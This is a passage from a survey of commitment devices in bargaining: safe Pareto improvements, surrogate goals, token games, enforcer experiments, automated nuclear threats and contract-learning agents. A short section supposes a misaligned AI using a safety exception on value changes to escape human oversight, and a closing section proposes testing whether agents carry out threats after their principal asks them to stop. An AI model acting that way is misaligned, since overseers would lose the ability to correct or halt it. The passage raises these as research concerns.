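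A safe Pareto improvement is safe only relative to the strategies the agents apply it to, so an agent may want assurance about how the other side chose its strategy. DiGiovanni considers two conditions. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side were not taking part in the improvement. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

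An agent could meet the first condition and fail the second. It might demand 60% of a pie whether or not the other side takes part, but only because it expects the other side to take part. If it knew the other side wouldn't, it would demand 50%. In the example with 90% locks, the players also meet the first condition, because neither sees the other's choice before making its own. They fail the second, because B would have held back if it had known that A would not honour the softer outcome. Participation independence therefore isn't enough to prevent this kind of moral hazard. DiGiovanni treats it as an open question whether agents need the stronger condition.

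The effect of a surrogate goal depends on whether the company adopts it before or after setting its bargaining policy. If the company gives its agent the surrogate goal first, the agent that then decides how hard to bargain cares about the things an extorter will threaten. If the company sets the policy first, knowing that a surrogate goal will shield it later, it has less reason to be careful.

### Checking the promise afterwards

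Surrogate goals require outsiders to believe that a delegate really cares about something, which is hard to verify in people and in large neural networks. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for improvements that rely only on commitments to observable actions, so others can check afterwards whether the players kept them.

In the main example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim either the whole seaway or only the disputed part, by announcing the claim or by sending its navy. Claiming the whole seaway is worse for a country whatever the other does, so both would normally claim only the disputed part.

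The countries instead agree to play a *token game* first. Each writes "announcement" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. The words have no effect by themselves, but the countries have promised to carry out a particular lottery over real actions for each pair of words.

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game | What the countries then do |
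|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Share control 20% of the time; otherwise claim everything, with equal chances for each to send its navy |
| First chooses navy, second announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Claim everything, with the first sending its navy two thirds of the time and the second one third |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Share control half the time and fight over the disputed part half the time |

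Every payoff in the token game is 2 plus 0.6 times the original payoff. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last case, but their formula gives −4.) The countries therefore face the same strategic problem in both games and should choose the same way. Whatever they choose, neither does worse in the token game, and usually at least one does better. The improvement comes from full claims to the seaway, which are worth more in total but neither country would make without the agreement.

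Courts or reputation could enforce such an agreement, and so could an automated enforcer holding deposits, but the deposits would have to be large. For example, the lottery might tell one country to announce a claim to the whole seaway while the other sends its navy, which would give the first country a payoff of −1. If it claimed only the disputed part instead, it could provoke international outrage at the other country's full claim and get 10. Its deposit would have to exceed the gain of 11 to prevent this.

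The last row of the table is harder to handle, because the lottery may require a real war. Both countries would rather share control than fight. If they expect to cancel the war, choosing "navy" becomes less dangerous and the two games are no longer equivalent. Deposits that each country forfeits to the other don't help, because if both refuse to fight, the payments cancel out. The enforcer would have to destroy the money or give it to somebody neither country could bargain with.

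Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider two other kinds of promise. In the first, *disarmament*, players give up certain actions. Deciding whether this can produce a safe improvement is NP-complete. In the second, players who can prove what they would have done by default promise to replace any wasteful result with a better one. This works whenever the original game could end wastefully, but credibly revealing a default may be as hard as revealing a goal.

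### Selling the risk to an outsider

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends token games by letting players pay each other or an outsider. It uses a version of Chicken in which both players get −9 if they both dare and 3 if they both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1.

The players promise that if both choose "dare" in the token game, they will actually swerve. Before they play, they sell an outsider a security that 12 must be paid on by each player if both dare. That payment leaves each player with −9, the same as a crash would, so they have as much reason as before to avoid that result, but no crash happens. If the buyer thinks each player will dare one time in six, the security is worth 24 × 1/36, or two thirds. The players split the price and gain a third each, whatever they then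 do.

The sale must not affect how the players play, so they cannot make other commitments beforehand to raise the price, the buyer cannot influence them, and the players don't learn the price until they have finished. They must also be able to pay 12 when they lose. Because the scheme replaces a war or a crash with a debt, it suits disputes over money better than disputes between agents fighting for survival.

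To see how often these methods help, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Token games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because the players could divide the gains in more ways.

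### Closing off the option too early

Even if these schemes work, an agent can use them only if no earlier commitment rules them out. A machine that will carry out a threat whatever the other side proposes cannot switch to a simulated war. An agent racing to commit first may also bind itself before anyone has thought of including a clause that allows the switch.

Safety rules could have the same effect by accident. DiGiovanni imagines an AI forbidden to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve the change, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and thinks this would add little risk. That seems optimistic, because the AI itself would have to judge whether the exception applied, and a misaligned system might use it to escape human oversight.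 Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a surrogate goal themselves while they can still supervise the change.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but not with overwhelming probability. He reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the concept, even when given substantial context. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when a user asks for one.

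## Experiments with people and artificial agents

Commitment theory usually assumes that players calculate correctly and that devices work as designed. Experiments can test whether real players respond to an enforcer as the theory predicts, and whether they will pay to have one. In most experiments the researchers supply and run the device, so the results are better evidence of what an irrevocable enforcer does than of whether anyone could build one.

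### A machine that fines the lowest contributor

In *Gun for hire*, Andreoni and Gee (2012) tested an automatic fine in a four-person game similar to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player had five tokens. A token paid $3 to a player who kept it, or $2 to each of the four players if it was put into a common fund. Keeping a token therefore gained its owner $1 but reduced the group's total earnings by $5. Each player earned $15 if everyone kept all their tokens and $40 if everyone contributed them all.

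The enforcer was a computer that fined only the lowest contributor, by just enough to leave that player $3 worse off than the second lowest. Suppose the players give 5, 5, 4 and 2 tokens. Before the fine, the player who gave 2 is $6 ahead of the player who gave 4, so the computer takes $9. If several players tied for lowest, each paid a fine. If all four gave the same amount below five tokens, each paid $3.

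Under this rule, each player wants to give slightly more than the lowest of the others. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to give all five tokens, and then nobody pays a fine. A player who gave four while the others gave five would gain $1 and lose $6. The enforcer only has to know what the two lowest contributors gave.

The experiment had 192 subjects, who changed groups at random after every round. They played ten rounds under one set of rules and ten under another. The table shows the results for those who began without any punishment.

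| Rules | Average tokens given | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment (first ten rounds) | 1.56 | $23.82 |
| Automatic fine imposed | 4.57 | $37.28 |
| Group can hire the automatic fine | 4.16 | $35.44 |
| Players can punish each other | 4.11 | $30.69 |

Players who could punish each other paid $1 to take $3 from someone else. Punishment raised contributions almost as much as the option to hire the machine, but it used up $5.86 per person each round, compared with $1.35 when groups could hire the machine.

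Hiring the machine cost a group $2, and each player could offer up to $1. Groups hired it 85% of the time and usually paid more than they had to. When they failed to hire it, they gave an average of only 0.71 tokens each, though those groups may have been less cooperative to begin with.

Other subjects started with ten rounds of punishing each other. When they could then hire the machine too, they did so 72% of the time and earned $31.87 a round, compared with $22.89 for those who never had the option. They also spent much less on punishing each other. Taking a dollar from someone cost more through the machine (about 51 cents) than directly (33 cents).

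Some of these comparisons are shaky. Andreoni and Gee ran only three or four sessions of each treatment, and among subjects who began without punishment, the machine's advantage over peer punishment shrank in the last five rounds. People who could only punish each other also earned $7.80 more per round if they had started without punishment than if they had been punishing each other from the start. This difference, which Andreoni and Gee found surprising and did not explain, is about as large as the benefits they attribute to the machine.

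Hiring was also easier to achieve than joint adoption, which requires everyone's consent. Two players could raise the $2 between them, and the other two would be subject to the fine even if they paid nothing. The high hiring rate therefore shows only that most groups had enough players willing to pay.

Nobody could cancel a fine once the computer had imposed it. The players would have had a shared interest in doing so, because the fines destroyed money, but they had no chance to negotiate. Andreoni and Gee add that a human enforcer might abuse the position, whereas their computer always followed the rule.

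The computer also detected every contribution at no cost. In an experiment by Gee, where detection was not automatic, free-riders would pay to detect other free-riders when players punished each other directly, but not when the group as a whole imposed the sanctions. A group might therefore struggle to fund an enforcer that needs expensive monitoring, even if everyone would gain from it.

### Delegates in bargaining

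Experiments on bargaining have mostly used human delegates. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, noted that face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory but seems to break down often in the real world. They suggested that this is because real bargaining usually takes place between agents, and they found that bargaining was substantially less efficient between agents than between principals.

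In the ultimatum game in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, whether delegation was compulsory or optional. Commitment cannot explain this gain, because the proposer in an ultimatum game makes a final offer even without a delegate. Responders may be less inclined to punish a low offer when it comes through somebody else.

Responders whose delegation was unobserved got a smaller share, even though they lack a credible threat and so might seem to have more to gain. Proposers thought the responders' delegates would be more willing to accept tough offers, whereas Koçkesen and Ok's theory suggests that proposers will take a paid delegate as a sign of tough instructions. The two settings may differ in important details, such as whether the proposer can see what the delegate cost. Still, an AI agent that relies on secret instructions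 to make its sub-agent look tough could get a worse deal than if it had bargained for itself.

People also lie about delegating. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) studied a three-player ultimatum game in which proposers could let a third party divide the money, or divide it themselves and falsely claim that the third party had done so. Responders could veto the division but could not check the claim. Proposers made significant use of the option to lie. A responder who is told that a software agent set the terms has the same problem, unless there is a way to verify who set them.

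### Choosing through a program

Delegation to software might help people cooperate even if it does not frighten anyone. In a collective risk dilemma, members of a group must together contribute enough to avoid a likely loss, but each would prefer that the others contribute. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation promotes prosocial behavior in this setting. It also cites evidence that people act more selfishly in mixed groups of humans and machines than in all-human groups, and concludes that the results of such experiments appear to depend on the context.

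Celso de Melo and colleagues found that people cooperated with artificial agents about as much as with other people if the agents showed emotions such as sadness or joy. These displays may make people more cooperative, but they do not bind the agent, so they give no protection if the agent's principal changes its instructions.

Delegating to a program could help people for two reasons. Choosing a program in advance makes them think about the whole game before it starts, and it may also prevent them from reacting later out of anger or temptation. Only the second effect is a form of commitment. Researchers could separate the two by comparing programs that people can edit during the game with programs they cannot edit.

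### Automated nuclear threats

Experimenters cannot threaten people with serious harm, so the evidence on large threats comes from hypothetical scenarios. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the basic scenario, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, but does not explicitly threaten to use nuclear weapons.

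Participants then read a version in which he threatens to respond with at least one nuclear weapon, aimed at targets in Britain and other European countries. In the ordinary form of this threat, people control the launch. In the automated form, an AI system launches the weapon if Russia's sensors detect the forbidden action. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is switched on, which removes the problem of secrecy that undermined the Soviet system.

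Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 members of the public in 2023, about 1,060 more in early 2024, and 117 members of Parliament later that year. Each member of the public saw one form of the nuclear threat, while each MP saw both in random order.

When the threat was made explicit in the 2023 survey, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning rose from 35% to 56%, and support for defying it fell from 54% to 45%. The next table compares the automated threat with the ordinary one.

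| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of a launch if NATO defies the threat | 12 points higher | higher | no significant difference |
| Opposition to defying the threat | higher | no significant difference | slightly higher |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

The 2023 survey told people that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this sentence in 2024 because a real system might include an override. The difference in opposition was then not statistically significant, which fits the idea that a threat works less well when its maker can relent. But the two surveys used different people, and the 2024 version also dropped a sentence saying that Putin would make the final decision in the ordinary case. The comparison is therefore only weak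 evidence that irrevocability matters.

The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the ordinary one, although they thought a launch was about equally likely in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody can reason with, or they may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

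A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying makes the harm less likely. In the public's 2023 answers, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch after defiance by about 12 points and that of a mistaken launch without defiance by about 13. On these averages, people had no more to gain by complying with the automated threat than with the ordinary one, so it is also puzzling that they were more reluctant to defy it.

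Schwartz and Horowitz say that fear of accidents might encourage a target to back down. That would make sense if backing down led Russia to switch the system off, but this isn't guaranteed in the scenario. People may instead have reacted to a general sense of danger. If so, people could concede to a frightening machine even when its errors mean that conceding gains them little.

Explicit threats also had disadvantages for Russia, because they made the public see it as more dangerous, increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly add to these effects. All the answers were hypothetical, so participants could say they would defy the threat without facing any consequences.

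### Contracts between learning programs

In an early test with artificial agents, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, used reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. One agent could propose a contract that moved reward between agents depending on what they did. Any other agent could veto it, but if they all accepted, the contract held for the rest of the game.

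Christoffersen and colleagues proved that every subgame-perfect equilibrium then gives the agents the highest possible total reward, if they can see everything relevant and the proposer has a rich enough choice of contracts. The division may still be unfair, because the proposer can charge the others for signing and keep the whole gain.

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, A could propose that a defector pay the other player 2.5, and charge B almost 2 to sign. Both would then cooperate. A would end up with almost 5, and B with slightly more than the 1 it would get by refusing. A one-sided fine would leave B worse off. The veto prevents that, but A still gets almost all of the benefit.

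Christoffersen and colleagues show that allowing several agents to make proposals can bring inefficiency back, even though it might seem fairer. An agent may use its own contract to improve what it would get by rejecting another agent's.

They tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents, running each case five times. In Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. A contract could pay a cleaner for each piece of waste removed, with the others sharing the cost. In another game, an ambulance that loses 100 for each moment of delay could pay the cars ahead to let it through.

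The experiments mainly compared agents that could make contracts with agents that learned selfishly, agents that could gift each other reward without a contract, and a single controller trained to run all the agents for their joint benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts led to the best joint outcome for all three group sizes, while selfish learning and gifts did not.

Standard training did poorly with contracts in the larger versions of Cleanup. An agent could not tell whether a contract was worth signing until everyone had learned how to behave under it, and by then the agent might have settled on a bad contract. Christoffersen and colleagues solved this by first having the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts, then freezing their behaviour in the game and training them only to propose and accept contracts.

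With this method, contracts did as well as or better than the single controller in almost all the complex games. The controller can do worse because it has to search through every combination of the agents' actions, which makes learning harder. The main exception was a two-agent game of harvesting apples, where selfish learning worked best because the agents had so much room that they hardly got in each other's way.

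The agents could refuse a contract. If they accepted one, they could still defect, but they could not withhold the payment because it was built into their reward. The researchers designed the terms for each game, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. The results therefore show that simple learners can recognise and use a good contract, but not whether they could write or enforce one.

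These programs were trained from scratch for a single game. Agents built on language models can already read a contract in ordinary language, so they may not need the same kind of practice. But they could have a related problem if they cannot predict how other agents will behave once a contract is in force.

### Pledges in a simulated AI race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, compared punishment by competitors with punishment by an institution, using an evolutionary simulation without people or working AI systems. In the model, 100 developers race in pairs for a large prize and tend to copy the most successful strategies.

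A developer can take safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skip them. In the main example, developers who skip them work 1.5 times as fast but risk a disaster that wipes out their winnings. The effect of this choice depends on how likely a disaster is:

- If the risk is below about 33%, the developers do better as a group when they all skip the precautions, because the extra speed outweighs the risk.
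- Between about 33% and 78%, they would do better if they all took precautions, but skipping them spreads anyway.
- Above about 78%, taking precautions spreads without any enforcement.

Punishment slows an offender down. Punishing everyone who skips precautions can discourage risk-taking even where developers would benefit from taking the risk. Punishment that is weak or expensive to carry out leaves too much risk-taking in the middle range.

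Han and colleagues therefore let developers pledge to take precautions. A pledge takes effect only if both competitors make one, and only those who break it face punishment. When the risk is low, the most successful developers refuse to pledge and openly skip the precautions. When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers pledge, keep their pledge and punish anyone who breaks theirs. If a competitor refuses to pledge, these developers skip precautions too, so the competitor cannot gain by racing against a slower, safer opponent. This is a conditional commitment much like the matching rule in the prisoner's dilemma.

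Competitors who punish others also slow themselves down. If this slowdown is too large relative to the harm they inflict, some developers make pledges they don't intend to keep. Punishment by an institution produces results similar to those of effective peer punishment, though a smaller penalty works less well in the middle range. But the model's institution loses nothing by punishing and makes no mistakes, so the simulation cannot show that a real regulator would do better than competitors.

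Developers in the model can refuse to pledge, but they cannot withdraw once a pledge takes effect. Han and colleagues assume that the institution will punish breaches. They also count only what the developers gain and lose. A disaster destroys the winnings of the developer that took the risk and harms nobody else. If a disaster could also hurt the public, skipping precautions might do more harm than good even at a low risk, and the freedom to refuse a pledge would leave the public exposed.

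### Language-model agents

Pactum's AI agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart and close deals in days instead of weeks or months, according to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. In many economic games, people cooperate less with machines than with other people, a finding known as the "machine penalty". In the paper, language-model agents overcame this penalty by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically.

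That result concerns how an agent behaves and does not depend on anything that would stop its principal from changing that behaviour.

### Predictions still to test

None of these experiments gave a principal a machine that makes threats and varied how easily the principal could withdraw it. The pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues came closest because it let some participants override an algorithm, but it was about sustaining high prices in a repeated game.

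Researchers could run a sharper test with the ultimatum game by giving responders a machine that rejects an offer of 1 and has an off switch that sometimes works. In theory, proposers should start making low offers once the switch works more than a third of the time. Real proposers would probably shift more gradually, because those who dislike risk would keep offering 3 even when the switch was fairly reliable. The experiment would show whether a partly reliable off switch really is worse for the responder than one that always works.

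These studies also leave out most of the coordination problem in the commitment folk theorem, because Andreoni and Gee offered one rule for the fine, and Christoffersen and colleagues let their agents choose only an amount. A real test would let both sides choose among many conditional commitments and measure how often their choices were compatible, with and without a chance to talk first.

Experiments on commitment races would need a different design, in which both sides could lock in a demand at any moment but could see the other's commitment only after a delay. Researchers could then shorten the delay and check whether players locked in incompatible demands less often or rushed to commit sooner. To test a surrogate goal, they would need to threaten a delegate with the loss of something its principal doesn't value, and measure whether it gave in as often as it did when threatened with the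 loss of something the principal does value.

Experiments with language-model agents first need to answer more basic questions, such as whether an agent will carry out a costly threat after its principal asks it to stop, and how often it pays an extorter whose program it can read. Researchers can run the same one-shot game thousands of times with fresh copies of a model, which would let them detect effects too small to find with a few dozen people. They would have to disguise the games, though, because a model's training data probably include the textbook versions and their solutions.
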